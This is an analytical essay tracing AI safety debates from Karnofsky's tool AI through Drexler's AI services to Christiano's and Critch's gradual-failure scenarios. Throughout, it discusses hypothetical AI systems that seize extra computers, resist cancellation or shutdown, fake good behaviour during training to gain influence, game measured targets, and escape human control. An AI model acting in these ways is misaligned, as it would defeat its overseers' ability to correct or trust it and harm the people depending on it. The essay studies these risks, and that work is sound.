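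The defence works for a map because drivers care about a few things, such as time and distance, which a fixed display can show. But a plan for reorganising a country's hospitals has thousands of effects, and the program has to select which ones to mention. Yudkowsky's example was a plan that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A tool that does not know people value their music might leave that out. The omission would not be deliberate, but it would come from the same ignorance of human values that makes agents dangerous. People can still question a tool's bad plan, refuse it or stop halfway, whereas an agent might not give them the chance. Armstrong replied that a tool searching for plans that succeed would favour those that people would not want to stop until it was too late. But the tool would do that only if its predictions included people's reactions along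 the way, as they probably would for any plan that people have to carry out themselves.

Much of the disagreement was about whether people could see how the machine reached its conclusions. One of Armstrong's readers suspected that Karnofsky was picturing a more transparent and less powerful machine than the one Armstrong was attacking. Another gave the example of a simple Bayesian spam filter, because people understand why it works and what to adjust when it fails. A third replied that anyone who wanted slightly better accuracy might switch to a support vector machine, whose training is easy to understand but whose resulting rule can be extremely complicated. If this trade-off between accuracy and transparency held for AI in general, competition would make tools opaque even if nobody turned them into agents.

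Yudkowsky also denied that the institute had been negligent, noting that tool AI had not struck John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or I. J. Good as the obvious solution. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of neglect, but it doesn't show that tool AI was the wrong idea.

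Yudkowsky answered the forecast directly only once, almost as an aside in the same passage. Karnofsky had said that software normally makes suggestions to people, and Yudkowsky replied that most lines of code do not. Computers reallocate memory without user approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how often software makes suggestions because they mainly notice the software that does. Engineers leave people out of the decision whenever human advice is more trouble than it is worth.

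This is a stronger argument than a list of counterexamples, because the same trade-offs will apply to future software. But a fuel controller is an agent only in the sense that it acts without human approval. The example supports a forecast that AI will act on its own, but it does not show that AI will pursue one goal across the whole world, which the agent picture also requires.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that choosing between designs like these requires full-time specialists, just as banks employ specialists to price interest-rate options. This argument supported having an organisation like the Singularity Institute, but it did not address whether tools were likely or safe. Karnofsky answered that donors should require an organisation to be more impressive the broader its mission is.

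In the comments, Karnofsky said that he could not have made sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but its developers had built a display that let him understand its predictions, and software developers solved such problems all the time. Yudkowsky said it would be much harder to work out why the program that won Netflix's million-dollar film recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms, recommended anything. He expected that keeping even some parts of an AI understandable to its programmers might account for 30% of his own difficulties. He also complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that favours its own conclusion.

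Karnofsky accepted that general AI might need very different methods from ordinary software, but he did not see why those methods would make it better to prove a design safe before running it than to build a tool and test it. He asked for examples of existing algorithms where the tool approach had failed, and suspected that the Netflix team did have good ways of seeing why their program recommended what it did. Neither had persuaded the other, and no general AI of either kind was available to test.

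### Would people build agents anyway?

Many readers thought the safety comparison was irrelevant. In the reposted thread, they listed driverless cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles, and predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions because machines were faster and better at making them. A systems administrator who commented on the original post said he did this at work. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

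The fullest version of this argument came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Its economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Suppose human approval takes up a share h of the time for each decision, and engineers make everything else s times faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

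If human approval takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up the rest can never make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. When approval takes half the time, the limit is 2. Making the rest 10 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of about 1.8, and making it 100 times faster raises that to only about 1.98. If the firm also removed the approval step, each decision would be 200 times faster than it was originally. The firm therefore loses more by waiting for a person as the machine improves.

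The person may also make the decisions worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

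The argument is convincing for trading and chess, but its strength depends on how much of the total time human review takes. If a drug trial takes two years and a committee spends a week approving it, the review is about 1% of the total, so removing the committee saves almost no time. Many of the decisions that people most want to keep in human hands are slow for other reasons. People can also approve a general policy in advance and let the machine handle individual cases, but then the machine acts as an agent between reviews. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

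The other half of the essay argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to compute and which data to gather. Suppose engineers want to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a part fails. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. If they can choose each temperature based on the previous result, they can halve the range every time and need about ten. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict the next move in Go from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

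AlphaGo was evidence against part of what Karnofsky had told Tallinn in 2011. He had observed that people themselves wrote the algorithms behind most useful superhuman programs, including the best chess programs. But he had also said that learning by trial and error could work where people fully understood the rules and could simulate the game. He doubted that it would produce general intelligence, because nobody could simulate the whole world. AlphaGo's victory did not refute that doubt, because Go has simple, fixed rules.

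Gwern uses "action" much more broadly than Karnofsky did. The essay's examples include choosing which parts of an image to examine, how long to compute, which training examples to use and how to design the network. But an image classifier that processes a blurred corner twice and then displays a label is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Evidence that such internal choices improve performance therefore does not show that agents will outcompete tools.

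Karnofsky's position is harder to defend when a system has to act on the world to get useful data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. An arm can improve if it makes its best attempt, sees what happens and tries again. Karnofsky would have had the tool recommend experiments for people to run. That could work, but every round would have to wait for a person, so the argument about intelligence largely becomes the argument about cost again.

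Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. The best result from a larger set of options cannot be worse than the best result from a smaller set contained in it:

best agent performance ≥ best tool performance

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible systems rather than the ones developers actually train. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks. He also acknowledges that systems with more choices are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and may need more data. With limited computing power and data, a tool could therefore perform better than an agent.

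The proof also doesn't account for safety. An employee with the company chequebook can do everything that an employee without one can do, but companies still don't give everyone a chequebook, because they also care about what an employee might do by mistake or out of greed. Gwern opens the essay by accepting that autonomous systems can do harm, and mainly disputes the forecast. If the essay is right, people will be tempted to build agents even when tools would be safer, which strengthens the case for some way of restraining them.

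Gwern quotes Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that a tool with a powerful internal search might begin to behave like an agent. Its plan for finding a solution might include acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone likely to interrupt it. Bostrom thought programmers might then do better to build an agent on purpose, since they could more easily see its goals.

In the other passage, Gwern challenges Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. Google earns advertising revenue from Maps, and Gwern assumes that the company constantly tests versions of the product to increase use. Drivers who follow the directions alter the traffic, and their phones send data on the results back to Google. Maps looks rather like an agent with a hidden goal when the company and its users are included. Karnofsky had considered only the software and its display. His description of the software may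 have been accurate, but a tool can still be part of a larger system that steers people.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Gwern's essay came too late to change Karnofsky's mind. He had decided by early 2015 that the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals posed a real risk. In September 2016 he explained the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and more fully in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

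The longer account shows that he had used tool AI partly to explain why experts didn't support the institute. He first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, and until about the middle of 2011 he did not think the disagreement over tools mattered much. It mattered more to him that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute. He concluded that the experts probably had a strong counterargument that they hadn't bothered to make. When he found that friends in technical fields often liked the tool idea, and that the institute's supporters had no good answer to it, he guessed that this was the missing counterargument.

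Karnofsky dropped that guess as he learned more about what experts thought. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed largely uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same case as the institute but more clearly, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it received a great deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI or machine-learning researcher use anything like his distinction against the book, which made him doubt that the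 distinction was important at all.

A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 confirmed the change. Reports from Open Philanthropy's representatives there helped convince Karnofsky that the experts had no powerful objection that they hadn't yet raised. He thought the open letter that followed was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

Karnofsky called this change in his view of the experts the most important factor, and it is almost entirely social evidence. He had predicted one reaction from the experts and saw another, which was good evidence about what they thought but much weaker evidence about tools. If most researchers had never considered the subject, as Karnofsky now believed, their failure to mention tool AI is weak evidence about whether it would work. His inference deserves some weight because a few researchers did engage with Bostrom's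 book, and some of them should have thought of his objection if it was as natural as he had believed. But his technical friends had thought of it, and he does not say that any of them had found a flaw in it.

Karnofsky's growing trust in the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as possible, was also social evidence. He became more inclined to believe its members had thought their arguments through. In the shorter account, he says his changes of mind helped cause one another. He thought better of the community partly because it had noticed AI risk early, and this higher opinion was part of why he took AI risk more seriously. Both judgments could still be right, but they cannot count as independent reasons.

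Karnofsky's evidence also included growing excitement about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. He now thought reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its decisions. He had recognised these possibilities before, but had thought them unlikely.

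This evidence counts against his original scheme more directly than anything he learned about the experts. People who write a planning program by hand can have it display the scored options instead of acting on them. A network trained by reward may also score each possible move, but it need not contain any readable account of where the move would lead, so the user of a tool would be approving plans largely on trust. Yudkowsky and Armstrong had warned of much the same difficulty in 2012, when it was still a conjecture about machines whose design was unknown.

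New arguments seem to have mattered least. Bostrom's book helped by stating old arguments more clearly and by drawing criticisms that Karnofsky found weak, but Karnofsky does not list Yudkowsky's reply among his reasons for changing his mind. He also did not say that he had been wrong to think tools safer. He wrote that the tool approach still had some potential, but that he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He was not certain that he had been right to change his mind.

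The safety claim therefore lasted longer than the forecast, but it had lost its most influential advocate. Karnofsky now favoured funding research on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy began making grants for it. His view of what was feasible still depended on reinforcement learning remaining the most likely route to general AI. That seemed more plausible in 2016 than it did a few years later, when models trained mainly to predict text took the lead.

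## What became of Drexler's AI services model?

Karnofsky and his critics had argued about what one capable program would do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead asked where the way companies develop AI would lead if it continued. His answer was the AI services model, in which nobody would need the single powerful agent that the safety community feared.

Drexler had made his name in nanotechnology, where he came to favour manufacturing with atomic precision over tiny machines that copy themselves. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) saw a clear parallel between this and Drexler's preference for AI services over a self-improving machine. Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in an office next door to Bostrom's, sharing it as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018. He also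 presented the ideas in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018).

### From research tools to general services

Drexler agreed that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could happen, perhaps very fast. He reasoned that if AI can eventually speed up any human task, it can eventually speed up all of AI research, since the parts people still do are human tasks. This doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself, because each improvement helps produce the next across a whole field of research. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Drexler cited programs from 2017 that already searched for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to decide where to search.

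Drexler thought that putting all of that research ability inside a single agent would make it harder to build without making it more useful. It would also lose the convenience of separating learning from doing. A scientist who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Similarly, a developer can train a system, stop the training, then test and release the fixed result. To improve it, the developer can pool data from every copy in use and train a new version.

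Drexler used "service" to mean any task that a system performs for a client. Rohin Shah, whose summary introduced many people to the report, defined it more narrowly as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. No service has to do everything, because some services make new ones. If a hospital wants to predict a side effect that no existing system can predict, development services can train a new system or combine several old ones. The collection of services is therefore generally intelligent in the sense that it can meet any request. It can include agents, such as self-driving cars and more independent systems that customers may order. But agents are optional products, and the research that produces them does not depend on them.

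### Two ways to design a drug

Suppose a company wants a drug for a liver disease. In the agent picture, the company gives this goal to a highly capable system, along with a budget and internet access. The system picks a protein to target, designs molecules, hires laboratories and plans the trials. Because it succeeds only if it eventually produces a cure, it has reasons to stay switched on, obtain more computers and stop its managers from cancelling the project.

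Under the services model, one system reads the literature and suggests proteins, and the company's scientists choose one. Another system proposes a thousand molecules that might bind to it. A third, rewarded for finding faults, predicts which molecules will be toxic, and a fourth works out how to make the rest. People oversee the laboratory tests and decide which molecule goes to trial. Each system needs only a description of its own task, and Drexler argued that automating medical research would not require anyone to define human welfare for a machine.

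Much depends on how tightly people limit each job. Suppose the molecule designer can do one unit of work a day, or can spend its first day taking over other people's computers and then do two units a day. Over a job of T days it achieves:

working normally: T

taking the computers first: 2(T − 1)

On a one-day job, taking the computers achieves nothing. On a two-day job the totals are equal, and on any longer job taking the computers gets more done. So a deadline removes the incentive only if the job ends before the extra resources have made up for the time spent taking them, and a more capable system might reach that point sooner. Ngo put a similar question to Shah, who answered that a service would take the resources if they helped. Shah hoped that no such opportunity would exist within the time allowed. As a further safeguard, Drexler suggested training systems on objectives that penalize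 resource use and side effects.

Even if each service is safe, the collection might behave like a single agent. Drexler thought safety researchers had been wrong to assume that it would. A company might have three services rank drugs A, B and C, and follow the majority.

| Service | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | A | B | C |
| Side effects | B | C | A |
| Cost | C | A | B |

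Two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. No single scale of value can fit all three results, so the company that follows their votes isn't maximising anything, even though each service's own ranking is consistent.

The example shows that a collection can lack a single goal, but a real collection may still have one. A later reader of the report objected that some groups of agents behave like a single maximiser. A drug company's departments disagree all the time, yet the company still pursues profit fairly reliably.

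Drexler thought people would eventually be able to build dangerous agents, probably with help from AI services. He hoped that by then other services would be monitoring for rogue systems, planning responses and strengthening defences. The safety of the future he described therefore depends on these protections being in place before anyone can build dangerous agents.

### The first readers

The report was taken seriously. LessWrong's moderators featured Shah's summary in January 2019, and one of them called Drexler's report one of the most interesting pieces of writing on AI alignment of the past year, despite disagreeing with large parts of it. Ngo had talked with Drexler several times and thought his ideas were well worth engaging with. That August, Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) brought them to the much wider readership of the blog Slate Star Codex.

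Almost everyone found *Reframing Superintelligence* hard to read. It runs to about 200 pages and 40 loosely connected sections, and Alexander wrote that its claims "start sounding the same after a while". Shah later said he had read it three or four times because he had so much trouble understanding it. In the preface, Drexler apologised for changes in his terminology and for making little effort to credit earlier work. Alexander's readers pointed out some of that work, noting that Hanson had already predicted many AIs instead of one and that Karnofsky had proposed tools in place of agents. Alexander thought that combining the two ideas more or less gave Drexler's thesis.

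Wei Dai was disappointed for a different reason. The final version gave only three short paragraphs to how AI might make human mistakes worse, such as by changing people's lives faster than their values and institutions can adapt. He had written several posts in response to an early draft, but did not cite it because it was circulating semi-privately and Drexler apparently did not want people to know about it.

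This explains why so much of the discussion was about summaries, but it doesn't count against the model. The vagueness of the word "service" is a more serious problem. Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced one fuzzy idea, general AI, with another. Wei Dai pointed out that services range from image classifiers to strategic planners, and that the advanced ones shade into general AI. If a system that plans a company's next ten years is a service, then a forecast of "services" rules out very little. Shah's definition helps, but he thought it would include a system that writes plans for someone else to carry out.

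### Would an integrated system win?

Most early critics repeated an objection made earlier to tool AI, that people would build agents because agents work better. Ngo turned this into a dilemma, arguing that it is hard to make even one very powerful service safe, but also hard to combine weak services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His own post was an example, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services for understanding an idea and for writing an essay would divide that work. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so a company that needed many services with overlapping abilities might save money by merging them. A system whose inner parts emerge from training may also outperform services whose roles people can state and understand. Machine-learning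 researchers had repeatedly found that systems trained "end-to-end", with all their parts adjusted at once to get the final result right, outperformed systems whose stages people had designed by hand.

Drexler replied to this kind of argument in emails that Shah published with his permission. He thought the apparent advantage of integrated agents came from "an illusion of simplicity", because calling a research department an agent hides the work it does, but all of that work still has to happen.

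Drexler was right that a boundary does not make its contents simpler, but the critics' argument required only that a training process could find those contents without human help. In the drug company, the toxicity service might give each molecule a score that chemists can read. If engineers trained that service and the molecule designer together, the two might exchange thousands of numbers that no chemist understands, and produce better drugs. The company would then have to choose between better drugs and a toxicity check it can inspect. Shah predicted that for any given task, modular systems would come first and integrated ones would gradually replace them as computing power and data increased. He was less sure that the integrated systems would have long-term goals, since developers would still train them for particular tasks.

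Drexler argued that people would stay in charge because strategic decisions differ from tactical ones. In a battle or a fast market, speed can matter so much that people hand control to a machine. Strategic decisions are slower, the stakes are higher and people can evaluate the advice first, so he saw little reason for people to hand those over. Ngo doubted that this would last. He argued that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, shareholders have no reason to keep the executive. They might combine the two systems and tell them to maximise the company's value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion.

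Shah thought the human executive could stay, because checking advice wouldn't have to slow a company much when AI has done most of the thinking. Ngo answered that the AI would then be running the company, and people would have about as much control as a board of directors has today. That is still some control, as Shah noted, and boards do dismiss executives. But it is much weaker than the control Drexler described, in which the AI offers options and people decide.

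Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, connect both to the internet, and so have an agent almost as soon as the services existed. That would leave no time for the period of "unopposed preparation" that Drexler's defences depended on. Shah answered that this combination would differ from the agent Drexler had in mind, because people could still read the plan before anyone carried it out. He conceded that this difference did not clearly solve any major problem.

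The order in which AI services arrive also matters. Designing a weapon may take only narrow technical skill, while working out how a new technology will disrupt society seems to take broad judgment. If so, dangerous services will tend to arrive before protective ones. Wei Dai made this point, and within days Ngo withdrew the closing sentences of his post, which had favoured work on making modular AI more competitive. Such quick public reversals in response to a specific argument are rare in these debates.

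A strong defence would also have political drawbacks. If anyone can assemble a dangerous agent from common services, preventing this may mean restricting who can use the best AI and monitoring how they use it. Drexler expected services to make surveillance and coordination easier, but people who already held power would have the most influence over how to use both. The result might be a police state, even if it were safer than a world with rogue agents.

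### An addition or a replacement?

Ngo gave researchers a reason to keep working on agents even if services came first. Suppose agents carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and services a 5% risk. Research that removes a tenth of the risk from agents lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, while research that removes nine-tenths of the risk from services lowers it by only 4.5. Ngo was less confident in this view than in his others, and the calculation doesn't account for how many people already work on each problem. Shah pointed out that one person was working on the services model, compared with tens to hundreds on agents, so a second person on services might achieve more than an additional person on agents.

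In his 2019 report, Drexler still considered research on agents useful, including for finding better ways to define bounded tasks and for understanding when a set of services might start to behave strategically. In 2023 he wrote that his reframing was "additive rather than subtractive", and that he took the importance of concerns about agents for granted.

Readers had some reason to take Drexler's model as a rival picture of advanced AI. One section of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", and Drexler suggests in the preface that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable. Someone who accepted both claims could reasonably wonder why so much of the field's effort should go into controlling such agents. His more modest conclusion, that people should study more kinds of system, holds even if both claims are wrong, but most of his critics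 responded to the bolder claims.

### After the language models

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. By 2023 a later model, GPT-4, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and people reread Drexler with those abilities in mind.

Matthew Barnett, who still agreed with much of the report, argued that it had missed foundation models. He had taken it to mean that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest. He used invented prices to show what was wrong with this. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. But if a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, while all ten together cost $1.009 trillion.

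Companies that share a general model would therefore automate little for a long time, and then a great deal at once. Barnett expected a few firms to dominate, because only they could pay for the general model. He still expected specialised systems, since it would be wasteful to translate a menu with a model large enough to act as a chief executive. But most of them would be derived from a handful of general models. A fault in one of those models might spread through the whole economy, though regulators would also have fewer developers to watch.

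Barnett presented all this as an update to the services model, and one commenter agreed that concentration alone did not contradict the model. The commenter remembered Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building.

Daniel Kokotajlo thought Barnett gave Drexler too much credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. He replied that everybody, including Yudkowsky, had expected copies. He argued that what matters is how different the copies are from one another, and that the copies of ChatGPT are identical, with the same memories and much the same values, and an upgrade changes them all. Drexler had described a world of separate services that people could combine like software products, but Kokotajlo saw "three big labs with three big foundation models" and expected future systems to be even more unified.

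Barnett accepted that GPT-4 was less modular than Drexler had forecast, but argued that it did not act as a unit because its copies did not plan or work together towards a long-term goal. Different prompts also gave the copies different aims, and nobody had yet seen large groups of them coordinate. Kokotajlo answered that the copies had no factions because they were not yet doing much as agents, and that he saw little that would divide them if they ever tried to take power.

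They were partly talking about different things, since copies of a model can share a design without coordinating. But the shared design weakens Drexler's safety argument even if the copies never conspire, because he relied on critic models to catch the mistakes of designer models. If a critic that screens molecules for toxicity misses 10% of the dangerous ones, adding a second critic with independent errors cuts the misses to 1%, while adding a copy with the same blind spots leaves them at 10%. Drexler's answer was that developers can make models differ through training and prompts, and can deny them any memory of earlier dealings with one another. That may keep copies from conspiring, but it is less clear how far a new prompt removes a blind spot that a model acquired in its original training.

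### What Drexler conceded

Drexler went through the report section by section in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023). He thought the report's abstract model fitted the new reality quite well, even though the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

Some developments favoured Drexler's model. Researchers were using language models to produce training data for other language models and to judge their answers, so AI was improving AI without any system rewriting itself. Language models had also acquired broad knowledge of the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it. Drexler had suggested in 2019 that a system could learn to predict what people would approve of, and such systems now existed. An AI that tries to serve people can use one to conclude that they would not want it to turn everything into paperclips.

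He also conceded a good deal. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but one system now provided many of them. He said this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent must be more complex than a set of services. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. He was not reassured that language models lacked goals of their own, since someone could prompt them to play the part of a system bent on conquest.

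He tried to save the model by arguing that a general system can still do a narrow job. A model that knows chemistry, law and Greek can be used only to check molecules for toxicity, and its wider knowledge may make it better at that. The service is then a role, which does not need a separate system to fill it. This is a reasonable repair, but a general model working as a translator could plan a crime, which a program that can only translate could not. Safety therefore now depends on the training, permissions and supervision that keep the model to its role.

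Drexler was by then calling his preferred arrangement an "open agency", in which task-focused systems fill separate roles in an organisation that people can inspect, with fairly stable patterns of delegation between them. He knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable agency. He attributed the continued interest in unitary agents to intellectual and institutional inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and bragging rights. That list omits the reason Ngo had given four years earlier, that training a whole system at once might simply produce better results.

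### Who built on it?

The services model attracted much more attention than further development. The Effective Altruism Forum's bibliography on the subject, as of Pablo (2022), includes Alexander's review, Ngo's comments, two pieces by Shah, and responses by Hanson and the blogger Peter McCluskey, all from 2019. Tobias Baumann added another summary in 2020. Most of these pieces explain or assess what Drexler had written.

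Some people did try to use the services model. *A Conceptual Framework and Preliminary Proposals for AI Alignment and Safety in R&D*, which came out of a summer fellowship, used it to reinterpret the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, and looked at how it might help to certify that research designs are safe. But this was a single summer project by a self-described novice, not a research programme. Drexler remained the model's main developer.

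The early reviews suggest why few others worked on the model. Readers who expected integrated agents to prevail had no reason to switch to it, and Ngo's calculation gave even those who expected services to come first a reason not to. Ngo valued the model most as a research agenda, which depended on other people taking it up. A later reviewer on LessWrong said that the report had articulated intuitions many people already relied on and had moved the discussion forward, although those intuitions were not a very good model of general AI. That seems a fair description of the report's influence, which was mainly on how people argued.

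Interest in the model has picked up again. Drexler has continued the project in essays including "Framework for a Hypercapable World", and in January 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, publicly credited him. Other researchers have taken up related models in which general ability is spread across many systems. Clark's recognition is better evidence of Drexler's standing than of the accuracy of his forecasts, some of which have held up much better than others.

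| Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI will speed up AI research step by step, without a machine that rewrites itself | Borne out so far | Models help to train, test and program other models |
| Broad knowledge does not require long practice at acting in the world | Borne out | Language models gained it mainly from text |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | Borne out | Predicting approval still does not guarantee acting on it |
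| Specialised systems will provide most services | Refuted as first pictured | A few general models fill many roles |
| General agents are more complex to build than services | Largely refuted | Training can produce broad ability in one system |
| General agents offer no compelling value | Refuted as a forecast of demand | Developers sell them and customers use them |
| A collection of services need not act as one goal-seeker | Correct in principle, undecided in practice | Shared models make coordinated behaviour and shared faults more likely |
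| People will keep strategic decisions | Undecided | Formal approval may survive after real control has gone |
| Services will be able to contain dangerous agents | Undecided | Defenders and attackers can use the same models |

The last claim matters most for safety, and it has become harder to support. In 2019 Drexler could hope that people would have powerful services for years before anyone had a powerful agent. Developers now build both from the same models, so improving the services also improves the agents, and the defenders may get no head start.

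## Why did stories of gradual, many-system failure spread?

Two months after Drexler's report came out, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a much shorter post on LessWrong, *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote that the usual image of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. He told two other stories and added that none of the concerns in them were new. Researchers soon treated both as standard scenarios alongside Bostrom's, and at least two AI safety curricula link to the post.

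### A whimper and a bang

The first story is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder to improve by trial and error, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expected machine learning to make trial and error far more powerful, and so to widen the gap between goals that people can measure and goals they can't.

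Suppose a city has 100 burglaries a month and residents report all of them. Better patrols would prevent 10, so reports would fall to 90. A more tedious reporting procedure would make 30 victims give up, so reports would fall to 70. A system rewarded for reducing reported crime will choose the tedious procedure. The city can fix this by surveying victims, and Christiano thought such fixes would work for a while. But a more capable system will also find ways to influence the survey. Eventually checking the measures becomes too hard for people, so they automate the checking as well.

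Christiano imagined the same thing happening to company profits, investment advice and legislation. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they would be getting richer and the loss of control would look much like ordinary lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind. He called this "going out with a whimper".

His second story starts with training, which tries out an enormous number of policies (ways for a system to behave) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own ends will also score well if it can work out that behaving well will gain it influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. One reason for worry was Bostrom's earlier point that influence is useful for many different goals. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before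 it was clever enough to fake it.

Testing may not help, because giving more power to systems that seem nice rewards whatever is best at seeming nice. The influence-seekers would do useful work until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack made some automated systems fail, and those failures caused others. Once people could no longer recover from such a breakdown, the influence-seekers would have no more reason to cooperate. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", but he also described a quiet version in which generals give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

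### Companies without people

Both of Christiano's stories begin with AI systems that have the wrong goals. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, thought this left out much of the danger. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems it involved. They questioned whether solving the simplest case, in which one person instructs one system, would be enough, and went on to consider cases with many people and many systems. Their list of hazardous social conditions included the economic displacement of people and "human enfeeblement". But the report was a catalogue of 29 research directions, over 100 pages long, and neither it nor Critch's follow-up post in November 2020 contained concrete stories of extinction.

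*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021, describes several such failures. In the main story, the "Production Web", companies adopt software to help managers, and it works so well that it soon replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they can run without any business that employs people. Everyone gets cheap goods and the former staff get generous retirement packages, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, gradually run out.

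Critch then retold the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports until countries with looser rules pull ahead. The story ends the same way each time because competition drives the process, no matter who carries out each step. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down or correcting one company's AI would not stop the Production Web. Critch wanted more research on how AI systems and institutions could cooperate, and on how to reduce the competitive pressure.

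Christiano was not convinced, and asked in the comments why any company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI manager was aligned with the shareholders. He argued that such a manager would compete as hard as any other but spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes having enough oxygen to breathe. Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, also thought that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

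Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation is more a warning than a model, because it assumes that small errors compound and nobody corrects them. He better explained why nobody would correct them with a story about a company run by an AI manager. At first the board meets the AI regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. The AI warns that this will make its decisions worse, but obeys. Every board wishes that all the others would slow down too, but they never reach an agreement. The failure in this story is in the bargaining between owners, since the AI did what its owners asked.

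Much then depends on what it costs a company to look after people. Suppose companies earn 10% a year on what they own. A company that spends 1% of its earnings on human welfare grows by 9.9% a year, and after 50 years it is less than 5% smaller than a rival that spends nothing. A company that spends half its earnings grows by 5% a year and ends up about a tenth of the rival's size. Christiano thought the cost would be tiny. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected companies that ignored human values to gain a large advantage early on, during a period of rapid change. Neither had data on this, and there still isn't much.

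### What researchers believed by 2021

By the time Critch wrote, the community's reasons for concern had changed. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski published a comparison of the old and new arguments, which he had written while at the Future of Humanity Institute. The early case, above all in *Superintelligence*, had relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which also explained why people could not learn from earlier failures. Christiano and Katja Grace still worried about misaligned goals but no longer assumed the jump. Others relied on neither and worried about misuse, war or competition.

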